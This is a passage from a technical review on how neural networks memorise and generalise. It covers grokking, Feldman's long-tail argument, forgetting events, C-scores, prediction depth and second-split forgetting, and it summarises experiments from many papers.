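Muon, a newer optimiser, goes further by making equally large updates in all the independent directions of a weight matrix. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon learned rare classes better than Adam did. But Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that Muon learns strong and weak features in parallel only when each step uses the whole dataset. With small batches, it again learns strong features before weak ones. They attribute this to noise in the small-batch gradient. A strong signal still has the right sign nearly every time, while a weak one has it only slightly more often than not, so the average update again depends on the strength of the signal.

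These experiments concern rare classes and weak features, which are not quite the same as atypical images within a common class, but they suggest that the delay before a network learns something rare depends partly on the optimiser. That would fit Sharon and Dar's observation that the blocks of similar epochs were clearer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam.

### Early progress on difficult images

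If this view is right, a network should also make some progress on difficult examples already in the first epochs. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, looked for this early progress with turn-over dropout, a method of estimating self-influence that takes little computation. A fixed random mask for each training example splits the network into two parts, only one of which trains on that example. The difference in loss between the two parts estimates how much the network memorised the example, without the thousands of training runs that Feldman and Zhang needed.

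Liu and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, with 20,000 of the 60,000 digits given random labels. Test accuracy peaked at about epoch 20, when the network had fitted the real labels but hardly any of the random ones. This agrees with the late-phase view, except that accuracy on the random labels had already improved slightly in the first epochs.

They then used the memorisation scores to pick out easy and difficult images in the unaltered MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. Accuracy on both groups rose from the start, but faster for the easy images. On MNIST they also trained a network without the difficult digits, and concluded from the comparison that the improvement on those digits was not a side effect of learning the easy ones. This comparison is close to computing a memorisation score for the whole group at successive epochs. It probably overstates what each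 digit contributes by itself, because removing the group also removes any improvement on one difficult digit that came from training on the others.

Consistent with Chatterjee's account, the gradients of easy examples had much higher cosine similarity to one another than those of difficult examples. Easy examples also benefited from training on either group. In CIFAR-10, training only on difficult images substantially improved accuracy on easy ones, but training only on easy images did little for difficult ones.

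Their argument from gradients is weaker. For each example in a batch, they measured how far its gradient pointed along the batch gradient, and found that randomly labelled digits contributed more than correctly labelled ones throughout training. They took this as evidence that the network learns both at once. However, the batch gradient includes the example's own gradient, and a mislabelled digit has a large gradient because its loss is high. The step may lower that loss only briefly before the next few batches raise it again.

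### Nonlinear training widens the gap

A network's sense of which images are similar changes as it trains, and this affects the speeds too. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared ordinary training with a version in which the network's features hardly change. They replaced the network's output f with

f₀ + A(f − f₀)

where f₀ is the output before training and A is a constant. They also divided the learning rate by A². With A = 100, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. With A = 1, training is normal. Normal training is faster overall, so George and colleagues compared the two networks at points where they had reached the same training loss.

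One study ranked CIFAR-10 images by C-score, which measures how often networks trained without an image still classify it correctly. This is essentially the quantity that the memorisation score subtracts from accuracy on the image when it is included in training. Both a linearised network and a normally trained one learned the high-scoring images first, but the gap was wider in normal training, so nonlinear training gives easy images an extra advantage.

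The same happened with correctly labelled exceptions. In a set of 4,795 bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Under normal training, the network learned the birds with the usual background faster, which held back its learning of exceptions such as a duck walking on grass. This is useful evidence because a duck on grass is a natural kind of atypical example, unlike a frog with a random label. However, the network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network is trained from scratch.

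George and colleagues also solved a simple model in which the output depends on the squares of the weights. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, this model learns its features strictly one at a time, with each almost complete before the next starts to change. Strictly sequential learning therefore doesn't require a second mechanism. The model can also reverse the order in which the linear version would learn the same examples.

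George and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels is harder to fit into the single-process view. With 15% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the loss on the mislabelled images rose at first and fell only later, in both the normal and the nearly linear network. They call these a first and a second phase. Because the network initially gets worse on these images, "slower" is a poor description of how it learns them. Gradient coherence can still explain the initial rise, since correctly labelled images of the same class push the network the other way. But the invented model above leaves out this opposition, because its two directions never interact.

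### A gradual transition in language models

Researchers can separate the two kinds of knowledge more cleanly in language models, because they can design the language themselves. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, made a language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence had one word from each category. Words from five of the categories formed a core that always had the same order, and the sixth word could come before or after it. The models trained on half of the possible cores.

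They measured, in bits, how surprising each sentence was to the model. Guessing at random among 60 words gives 6 × log₂60, or about 35.4 bits. A model that knew the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, would need

log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.9 bits

since there are two possible orders and ten choices for each of six words. If a training sentence falls below 20.9 bits on average, the model must know something about that sentence in particular.

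Early in training, the surprise fell towards this limit for both training and unseen sentences. In the smallest of three transformers, it stayed near the limit for a million steps. In the middle one, it gradually fell below the limit for training sentences and rose again for unseen ones. This divergence was much stronger in the largest. Wang and colleagues describe a smooth transition with no clear boundary.

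In a second artificial language, Wang and colleagues tested points in the model's internal space that lay between real words. The largest model organised these empty regions within 300 steps, so that it made sensible predictions from a point near one category. Much later, this structure broke down, although the model still did fairly well on real words. They suggest that updates first reshape the whole space and then increasingly affect only the regions near the training data.

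This supports a gradual change but not every part of the single-process view. Generalisation still came first, and a shift from global to local updates sounds like a change in kind, even if it has no boundary. Every sentence in the first language was equally typical, so the experiment can't show whether atypical examples are slower. The reported curves are also averages over thousands of sentences, so they could be smooth even if the model learned each sentence abruptly.

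Results from other language models are mixed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorisation and generalisation emerge in parallel in the Pythia models, at around step 5,000, but divides the development of memorisation into three phases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models trained on tasks such as addition, with some of the training answers wrong. It reports a generalisation stage, in which the models answered even the mislabelled problems correctly, and then a memorisation stage, in which they learned the wrong answers.

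### When a difference in speed amounts to a phase

A defender of the late-phase view can reply that a large enough difference in speed amounts to a separate phase for practical purposes. At t = 100, the two-layer model has learned the typical examples almost perfectly and the atypical one hardly at all, even though the same equation governs both. Early stopping works because of this gap, as does discarding high-loss images during Feng and Tu's plateau.

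The reply has some force, partly because "one process" can mean very little. Any network trained by gradient descent follows one update rule throughout, so no experiment on it could find a second. The view has content only if it includes an explanation of what sets the speeds, which here is similarity between gradients. The boundaries that Feng and Tu measured don't contradict that explanation, since the angle between two gradients can change sign under a fixed rule, but describing some examples as "slower" to learn leaves those boundaries out.

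The views also differ in practice over whether the network starts learning atypical examples together, late in training. In the two-layer model, an example's starting time depends on how common it is. An example that makes up 2% of the data would be 10% learned at t ≈ 175, compared with t ≈ 351 for 1% and t ≈ 701 for 0.5%. A natural dataset contains many degrees of rarity, so even if the network learned each example abruptly, the starting times would be spread over most of training and no single boundary would separate learning from memorising. Randomly labelled images are all about equally isolated, so the network would begin to fit them at about the same time. This may be why phases look clear in experiments with planted errors and are much harder to find without them.

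## The view that memorising and generalising depend on each other

On this view, a network has to memorise some examples to generalise well, and it uses the general patterns it has learned when it memorises. Neither process has to come first. The evidence that networks need to memorise is mostly mathematical. Most of the other evidence comes from small language models, and the claims are not entirely consistent.

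### Why fitting a single example can pay

Feldman starts by observing that a class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, which differ in species, viewing angle and surroundings. A few are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long-tailed distribution. Even in a large training set, many rare subpopulations will appear only once, and many others not at all.

If a training image is the only one from its subpopulation, and the network cannot work out its label from the rest of the data, the network can fit it only by memorising the label. Whether that helps with new images depends on how common the subpopulation is. With n training images, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data is likely to appear again in a test set of similar size, but one that makes up 1/n² almost certainly will not. The two look the same in the training set, where each is a single image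 without close neighbours, so the network has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit of the more common one.

For example, take a training set of 100,000 images and 10,000 rare subpopulations, each of which makes up 1/100,000 of the data. The chance that a given subpopulation appears exactly once is

100,000 × (1/100,000) × (1 − 1/100,000)^99,999 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

About 3,680 subpopulations have a single training image, and together they account for about 3.7% of new images. A network that leaves those single images unfitted and gets the new ones wrong has a test accuracy about 3.7 points lower than one that memorises them and recognises other members of the same subpopulations. With ten classes, lucky guesses would reduce the loss to about 3.3 points. Roughly another 3,680 subpopulations do not appear in the training set at all, and memorising cannot help with those.

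Suppose a further 10% of the data comes from a billion subpopulations, each making up one ten-billionth of the total. They contribute about 10,000 training images, nearly all of them the only example from their subpopulation. Memorising all 10,000 would raise test accuracy by only a ten-thousandth of a point. But the learner cannot distinguish them from the 3,680 useful single examples, and if it memorises only a random half of all the single examples, it loses about 1.8 points of accuracy.

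Feldman's theorem makes this general. For single examples it gives

expected test error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples left unfitted)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one training example came from it. In the first version of the example, τ₁ is 1/n. Adding the extremely rare subpopulations lowers it to about 0.27/n, but there are also more single examples, so the total cost hardly changes.

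Feldman also analyses a more realistic case, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is at least 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. In a task with ten classes, where the best achievable error is about 15%, failing to fit these examples raises the error by about 7 percentage points.

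### What the argument assumes

Feldman's argument requires that the learner not know the subpopulation frequencies in advance, since a learner that did could skip the useless examples with almost no loss of accuracy. The learner must also be unable to predict the labels of rare subpopulations without seeing them. Fitting one example has to improve predictions for others from the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. He proves that coupling occurs in linear classifiers when the subpopulations are different enough from one another, and argues that it is likely in deep networks. Finally, enough of the data has to come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n. If every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than that, failing to fit the examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation adds almost no error, however many there are.

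The argument also covers some mislabelled examples. When labels can be wrong, Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting a single example by the difference between the probability that its recorded label is correct and the probability of the likeliest alternative. An isolated picture is therefore worth fitting if the annotator was probably right, even though some such labels will be wrong. But if one frog among thousands of ordinary frogs is labelled "ship", the network can infer the true label from the others, so it gains nothing from fitting the wrong one and may do worse. Most planted errors are of this kind, so the harm they cause is weak evidence about whether memorising rare images is useful.

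Feldman also interprets the dropout result of Arpit and colleagues differently. They took it as a sign that networks can learn without memorising, but most of their regularised networks still fitted the real training data almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. By Feldman's definition, those networks were memorising a good deal, regardless of how dropout affected their ability to fit random labels. Feldman and Zhang later found pairs of similar training and test images of the kind the theory predicts.

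It is less certain how much real data meets the assumptions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that the need to memorise single examples is established in theoretical settings but unclear for more typical datasets. Usynin and colleagues add that a network may strongly memorise an example without this significantly affecting any test image.

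Feldman's theorem applies to any learning algorithm, so it leaves open whether gradient descent on a neural network would obtain the benefit. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, show that it can. Their images consist of signal and noise, as in the two-stage theory of label noise, but the noise varies in a different way within each class, as the quirks of handwritten sevens differ from those of handwritten threes. By memorising the noise in its training images, the network then picks up hidden features that help it classify other unusual members of the class. For class k compared with class j, this works when the following ratio is large:

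n_k × ‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (n_j × ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)

Here n_k is the number of training images in class k, and the matrix A_k determines the shape of that class's noise. The ratio is large when the noise in class k resembles itself much more than it resembles the noise in class j. Memorising is harmful if both this ratio and the signal strength are small. Since n_j is in the denominator, adding images to one class may make the unusual members of another harder to classify.

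Neither theorem establishes when memorisation happens. A network could meet Feldman's bound by memorising all its single examples in the last epoch, so his argument is compatible with a late phase. It conflicts only with the idea that all late memorisation is harmful.

### One predictor for rules and facts

Even if memorising is useful, it might compete with learning the general rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when one predictor can do both. Each training input is a random vector x. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w⋆ · x for a fixed hidden vector w⋆. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", +1 or −1 at random. The training data does not mark which labels are facts.

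The facts are ordinary label noise to the learner, but Farné and colleagues measure both how often a predictor gets the rule wrong on new inputs and how often the same predictor gets the facts wrong on the training inputs. A standard study of label noise would measure only the first error.

A linear model can't do well on both. If it found w⋆ exactly, it would get about half of the facts wrong, since they have nothing to do with the rule. Farné and colleagues then analysed kernel regression, which is in effect a linear model applied to a huge, fixed set of nonlinear features. Only two properties of the features matter in their analysis. The first, μ₁, is the strength of the features' linear part, which learns the rule. The second, μ⋆, is the strength of the nonlinear part, which can store facts. Regularisation with strength λ penalises large weights. As λ approaches zero, any kernel with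 some nonlinear part fits every fact, but this may not be the setting that learns the rule best. For squared-error loss, the best setting for the rule is

λ = μ₁² × [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − μ⋆²

or practically zero if the formula gives a negative number. With 10% facts, the square bracket is about 0.94. For features made with the common ReLU function, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² about 0.09, so the best λ is about 0.14, and at that setting the predictor forgets some of the facts. If μ⋆² is instead 0.94 times μ₁², the predictor needs no regularisation. It learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can and recalls every fact.

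In one case, with two rule-following examples for each input dimension, the lowest error on the rule was 20.84%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.08%. The gap matters more with larger datasets, because quadrupling the data eventually halves the kernel's error but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

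They tested learned features on CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels assigned to 1,228 automobiles in a training set of 6,144 images. They trained each network once without regularisation, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the amount that gave the best test accuracy left the network wrong on a substantial share of the automobile labels. Training a two-layer network reduced this trade-off between test accuracy and memorisation. With a trained four-layer network, the amount that gave the best test accuracy still let the network reproduce every automobile label.

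This is good evidence that memorising need not make a network generalise worse, though Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone explains the difference. The automobiles may also make the task easier. They look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network can probably store their labels without disturbing the boundary between the two animals, which would be harder with mislabelled cats. The model also shows only that the two abilities can coexist, not that either depends on the other.

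### Combining memorised features

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorised examples can help even with inputs unlike anything in the training set, if the network can combine what it has memorised. This is a stronger case for dependence than Feldman's account, in which a memorised example helps with new examples that resemble it.

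Their theory uses a linear model in which each input contains a few features and the answer is the sum of their values. Suppose the model has learned from many examples that two common features are worth 2 and 3. If a training example contains both of these and one rare feature, and its answer is 9, the rare feature must be worth 4, so one example is enough to learn it. After learning a second rare feature in the same way, the model can handle an input that contains both rare features, even though they never occurred together in training. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with noiseless labels and sufficiently rare tail features, the model recovers nearly all the features that appear in the training data. With noisy labels, the model's estimate for a feature that appeared only once is off by roughly the size of the noise in that example.

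Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks trained to add three handwritten digits. The training data also included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols from many alphabets. Each character was given a value from 0 to 9 and appeared only once in the training data. Each test input contained two of these characters, a combination that never occurred in training. They compared networks trained without weight decay, which fitted the training data almost perfectly, with networks trained with strong weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights at every step. The table gives the test losses.

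| How the network combines the three images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks in the first three rows did much better when they memorised. The network that mixed the images from the start did badly whether or not it memorised, so memorising helped only when the architecture let the network combine what it had stored.

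Weight decay affects more than memorisation, so part of the difference in this comparison may have another cause. The test also reused the same ten character images, so it measured whether the networks could recombine stored images, not whether they could recognise a new drawing of a rare character. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or coincides with an unrelated one.

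### Wrong answers built on right ones

Memorising can also depend on generalising. *Reason to Rote* examines what happens inside small language models as they memorise wrong answers. In one task, the models learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had random wrong sums. The generalisation stage, in which the models gave the true answers even to the corrupted problems, lasted until about step 5,000.

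These models kept computing the addition even after they had memorised the answer to a problem. The researchers decoded the first digit of the answer from the model's internal activity at successive layers. At a middle layer, they could decode the correct digit for about half of the corrupted problems and the memorised digit for only about a tenth. One layer later, they could almost never decode the correct digit, but could decode the memorised one nearly every time. The model seems to compute the correct answer first and then replace it with the memorised one.

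The researchers used a second task to test whether memorising relies on the general computation. The models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which required them to identify the mentor first. A model that had memorised a wrong answer to the whole question would not, in principle, need to know who the mentor was. Yet when the researchers removed information about the mentor from the model's internal activity, the model became worse at giving the memorised wrong answers. Its ability to answer new questions correctly declined more, which suggests that the model also stored part of what it memorised elsewhere.

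The changes to individual neurons were small. One neuron in the addition model was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and this pattern stayed much the same after memorisation. But for one problem with a true sum of 7,564 and a recorded answer of 6,108, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier activity throughout a layer, the model lost much of what it had memorised but could still add.

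These models therefore memorised at a late and fairly distinct stage of training, consistent with the late-phase view, but they did not use a separate mechanism. Memorising relied on the models' ability to add, which mostly did not depend on the memorised answers. The models were small, the tasks were artificial, and every wrong answer was for a problem the model could already solve. A network memorising a rare photograph may have learned much less that it can use.

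### Grokking

The clearest exception to networks generalising first is grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly and generalises only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). One of the tasks was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Three divided by two is 50, for instance, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the table.

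The network fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed hardly any sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can come. In other runs, weight decay was the most effective way to help the network generalise from less data.

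The delay depended strongly on the size of the training set. In a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of the table removed from the training set raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the time by five to eight. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose closer together, so even in arithmetic the long delay appears mainly when there is barely enough data to find the rule.

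In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, text and molecules, showing that it is not peculiar to arithmetic. They also eliminated it in arithmetic. They attribute grokking to the size of the weights. Training loss is typically low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only within a certain range of sizes. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights reach the size at which it generalises.

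### A race between two learning times

More recent work attributes the order of memorising and generalising to which process is faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured two times for small transformers of different sizes. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit random labels, in a dataset that takes as much information to store as the arithmetic one. The generalisation time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. A network should memorise first and grok later if its memorisation time is shorter, and learn the rule without delay if its generalisation time is shorter.

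Larger networks are faster at both, but their advantage in memorising is greater. Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time:

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × exp(15.5 × f)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

P is the number of weights, p is the prime number at which the arithmetic wraps around, and f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the dataset would fill. They estimated this capacity at about 0.785 bits per weight. The following times are based on half of the division table for p = 97, which takes about 30,900 bits to store.

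| Number of weights | Share of capacity (f) | Memorisation time | Generalisation time | Expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.39 | About 1,300 epochs | About 290 epochs | Rule first |
| 300,000 | 0.13 | About 22 epochs | About 84 epochs | Memorising first |

The smaller network has more than twice the capacity it would need to memorise the table, but the formulas still predict that it learns the rule first. Memorisation comes first only if the network has enough capacity for it and gradient descent reaches it before the rule.

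Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed almost perfectly predicted the ranking of the sizes at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), but grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. The formulas also implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. They acknowledge that the two times are not fully independent, because a network may also be memorising while they measure its generalisation time.

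### How far the reversed order extends

Grokking shows that networks don't always learn general patterns before they memorise. Song and Ye found that the same kind of network, trained on the same task, can do either first, depending on its size. So the late-phase view can't be true of neural networks in general if it holds that memorising has to wait for general features.

The reversed order is also a problem for the interdependence view, because it suggests that memorising does not always require generalising. Memorising can build on generalising, as it did in *Reason to Rote*, where the models built their wrong answers on a computation they had already learned. But a network that fits its training data 100,000 steps before it shows any sign of the rule can hardly be relying on the rule in the same way. Song and Ye note from earlier work that parts of the general solution may form before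 test accuracy reveals them, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

On natural images, networks still usually seem to learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples. Power and colleagues describe the separation between fitting and generalising as much more pronounced in their arithmetic tasks than in natural data, and *Omnigrok* had to induce grokking with images. Attri and Guth's networks also fitted true labels on CIFAR-10 much faster than random ones. That comparison measures training accuracy, however, and Song and Ye leave the generalisation time on natural data to future work.

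Grokking also involves a different comparison from the one between ordinary and atypical images. Every equation in a division table follows the same rule, so none is an exception. Each equation is in effect an isolated example until the network finds the rule, after which all of them are typical. The order that reverses is between memorising and applying the rule, which are two ways of getting the same examples right. The arithmetic experiments leave open whether a network would ever fit a bobsled photographed from above before it fits ordinary bobsleds, and they give no reason to think it would.

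## Whether rare images are learned like mislabelled ones

Results from deliberately mislabelled images support the late-phase view more widely only if rare, correctly labelled images behave the same way during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* criticises current frameworks for treating the two kinds of image as one, although memorising them has different effects. Researchers can test whether the two behave alike using several methods that track individual images through training.

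### Forgetting events

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. To save computation, they checked each example only when it came up in a training batch. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never forgot it. 91.7% of the MNIST digits were unforgettable in all five runs, but only 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images were. The images that the network forgot most often looked unusual or ambiguous.

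If atypical images were learned in a late phase, the images forgotten most often should also be the ones the network first gets right late in training. The rank correlation between how often an image was forgotten and when the network first got it right was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The network first got many of the forgettable images right within three or four presentations. These early correct answers are weaker evidence against a late phase than they seem, because a network guessing at random among ten classes would get an image right at least once in four tries about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

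Toneva and colleagues also changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The images the network forgot most often were then mislabelled ones, and no mislabelled image was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less often when they kept their original labels. So a wrong label causes forgetting, but it doesn't follow that the network forgets unusual images for the same reason.

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) made similar measurements while fine-tuning a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both already trained on ImageNet, on retinal scans and on images of 200 bird species. Among images that a network forgot at least once, a correctly classified image had a 2% to 5% chance of becoming misclassified in any given epoch, and a misclassified one had a 47% to 70% chance of becoming correct again. These images switched back and forth between right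 and wrong, and hardly any showed a single lasting change.

Which images flickered depended partly on the network. Daga and Ramu fitted a forgetting rate to each image, and the rates from two runs of the same architecture had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.59. Between the two architectures, the correlation was only 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. Images from small classes did not have clearly higher forgetting rates, but this does not rule out an effect of rarity. Daga and Ramu drew scans from small classes more often to even out the exposure, the bird classes were all about the same size, and they did not measure how rare an image was within its class.

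### The C-score and learning speed

The consistency score, or C-score, of an image is the share of networks trained without it that classify it correctly. If networks always fit an image when they train on it, its memorisation score is roughly 1 − C. *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated C-scores by training up to 20,000 networks per dataset on random subsets of the data.

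They then grouped the CIFAR-10 images by C-score and trained a new network on all of them. The network learned groups with lower scores more slowly. The number of epochs in which the network classified an image correctly had a rank correlation of 0.864 with the image's C-score. This is strong evidence that late learning and memorisation usually go together, because the C-score comes from networks that never trained on the image.

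But the timing depended heavily on the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues lowered it in steps, as is common, and accuracy on the low-scoring images jumped when the rate fell. When they kept the rate at its highest value, 0.1, the network fitted these images only partly. At a fixed rate of 0.0008, it learned them alongside the regular ones, but its test accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 95.1% for the stepped schedule. The apparent start of a memorisation phase may therefore just be an effect of lowering the learning rate.

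Both rare and mislabelled images can have low C-scores, so these curves can't separate the two. One hint of a difference is that, as the training set grew, accuracy on the lowest-scoring held-out CIFAR-10 images fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these images resemble another class, so more data pulls the prediction further from the recorded label. If the images resembled nothing else, there would be no reason for accuracy to fall below chance.

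### Prediction depth

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a trained network needs to reach its prediction for an image. After each layer, they found the 30 training images that produced the most similar activity in the network and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final prediction. The prediction for an aeroplane against a clear sky might settle at layer 2, and the prediction for a more confusing aeroplane image only at the last layer.

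Baldock and colleagues found, on four datasets with three architectures, that networks on average settled on predictions for images with a low prediction depth earlier in training than for those with a high one. When they randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the votes in the earlier layers tended to match the true classes of the mislabelled images, while those in the last layers matched the recorded labels. Accuracy changed from layer to layer in the same way as it did from epoch to epoch.

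They could also compare an image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. They trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, so each image was held out from about 25 of them. The table shows the four extreme combinations of the two depths.

| Kind of image | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
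| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Mislabelled images; birds in flight against a blue background |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs; rare sub-groups of birds |

When mislabelled images and images from rare sub-groups are in the training set, both have a high depth, meaning that networks settle on a class for them only in the late layers. Judging by the general correlation between depth and time of learning, a network would learn both late. When a mislabelled image is held out of training, networks settle in the early layers on a class other than its label. For a held-out bird of a rare kind, they settle in the late layers, and different networks often give different answers. However, correctly labelled images of birds in flight fall into the same group as mislabelled images, because they look like aeroplanes.

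### Forgetting on a second half of the data

Maini and colleagues designed an experiment to separate kinds of examples that look alike by learning time:

1. Split the training set at random into halves A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example correctly. An example's learning time is the epoch after which the network always gets it right.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, while still testing it on A.
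4. Record each example's second-split forgetting time, the epoch after which the network never gets it right again. Some examples have none, because the network never permanently loses them.

In the mislabelling experiment, 10% of the CIFAR-10 images in each half had random wrong labels. The network learned many of these at the same time as correctly labelled images, but forgot them quickly once it trained on the other half. It remembered a large share of the correctly labelled images throughout.

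To test complex examples, they mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and again mislabelled 10% of each. The photographs are common in this dataset but harder to learn than the digits. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but retained them far better.

The rare examples came from the unequal CIFAR-100 groups described earlier. The smaller the group, the later the network learned its images, but forgetting depended little on group size. This may overstate how well networks retain isolated images, because even the smallest group, with 32 images, would have had about 16 in half B to refresh the network's memory. In a simulation where rare groups had only a few members in total, the network slowly forgot them.

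The reason for the difference is easiest to see in the linear model that Maini and colleagues analyse. Labels are +1 or −1, and an example's score is positive when the model predicts its recorded label. Training on B changes the score of an old example i by

change = Σⱼ αⱼ × yᵢyⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ)

Here j runs over the examples in B, αⱼ is a positive weight that reflects how strongly training used example j, and xᵢ · xⱼ measures how similar the two inputs are. For a mislabelled example, B contains many similar inputs with the opposite label, so most of the large terms are negative. For a complex example, B contains similar inputs with the same label, so the large terms are positive. For a rare example, B contains no very similar inputs, so the terms are small and have mixed signs.

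Suppose each example starts with a score of 1, and each related example in B shifts that score by 0.02. With 100 relatives in B, the mislabelled example falls to −1 and the complex one rises to 3. The rare example has few relatives there, so it stays near 1. At an intermediate point in training on B, the model has forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training on B, the influence of half A disappears, and the model does no better than chance on the rare example.

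Maini and colleagues also tested how well different measures identify deliberately mislabelled examples. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs classified correctly | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
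| Number of forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |

The low values for forgetting events are surprising given Toneva and colleagues' results. Maini and colleagues suggest that their network learned many mislabelled images so late that it had little time to forget them. Second-split forgetting is far better than learning time on the harder datasets, but counting the epochs in which an image is classified correctly does slightly better still on CIFAR-100. These figures mostly compare mislabelled images with ordinary ones, so they provide little evidence about how well the methods distinguish mislabelled images from rare ones.

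Removing training images is more informative on that point. When CIFAR-10 contained planted errors, removing the images that the network forgot first improved test accuracy, while removing those it learned last did little better than removing images at random. Without planted errors, removing the last-learned images was worse than random removal, so many of them were evidently useful, as Feldman's theory predicts for rare images.

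A practical weakness of second-split forgetting is that it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network can learn B without forgetting anything from A if the rate is very low, and may forget everything if it is very high.

*Late Stopping* (2023) offers some evidence that learning time can distinguish difficult but correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones. It measures how long a network takes to first give an example its recorded label for several epochs in a row. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) found that atypical and mislabelled images overlapped more and more during training, until the network's confidence could no longer separate them. Standard augmentation kept the two groups much further apart. It trains the network on altered copies of each image, which gives it more versions of an atypical image to learn from. The two papers' results are compatible if networks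 tend to learn mislabelled images later than difficult ones, with some overlap that depends on the training method.

### Images with a rival class

In both the prediction-depth and second-split experiments, some correctly labelled images behaved like mislabelled ones. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, it quickly forgot aeroplanes with green backgrounds and horses against the sky. Like mislabelled images, these look similar to many images with a different label.

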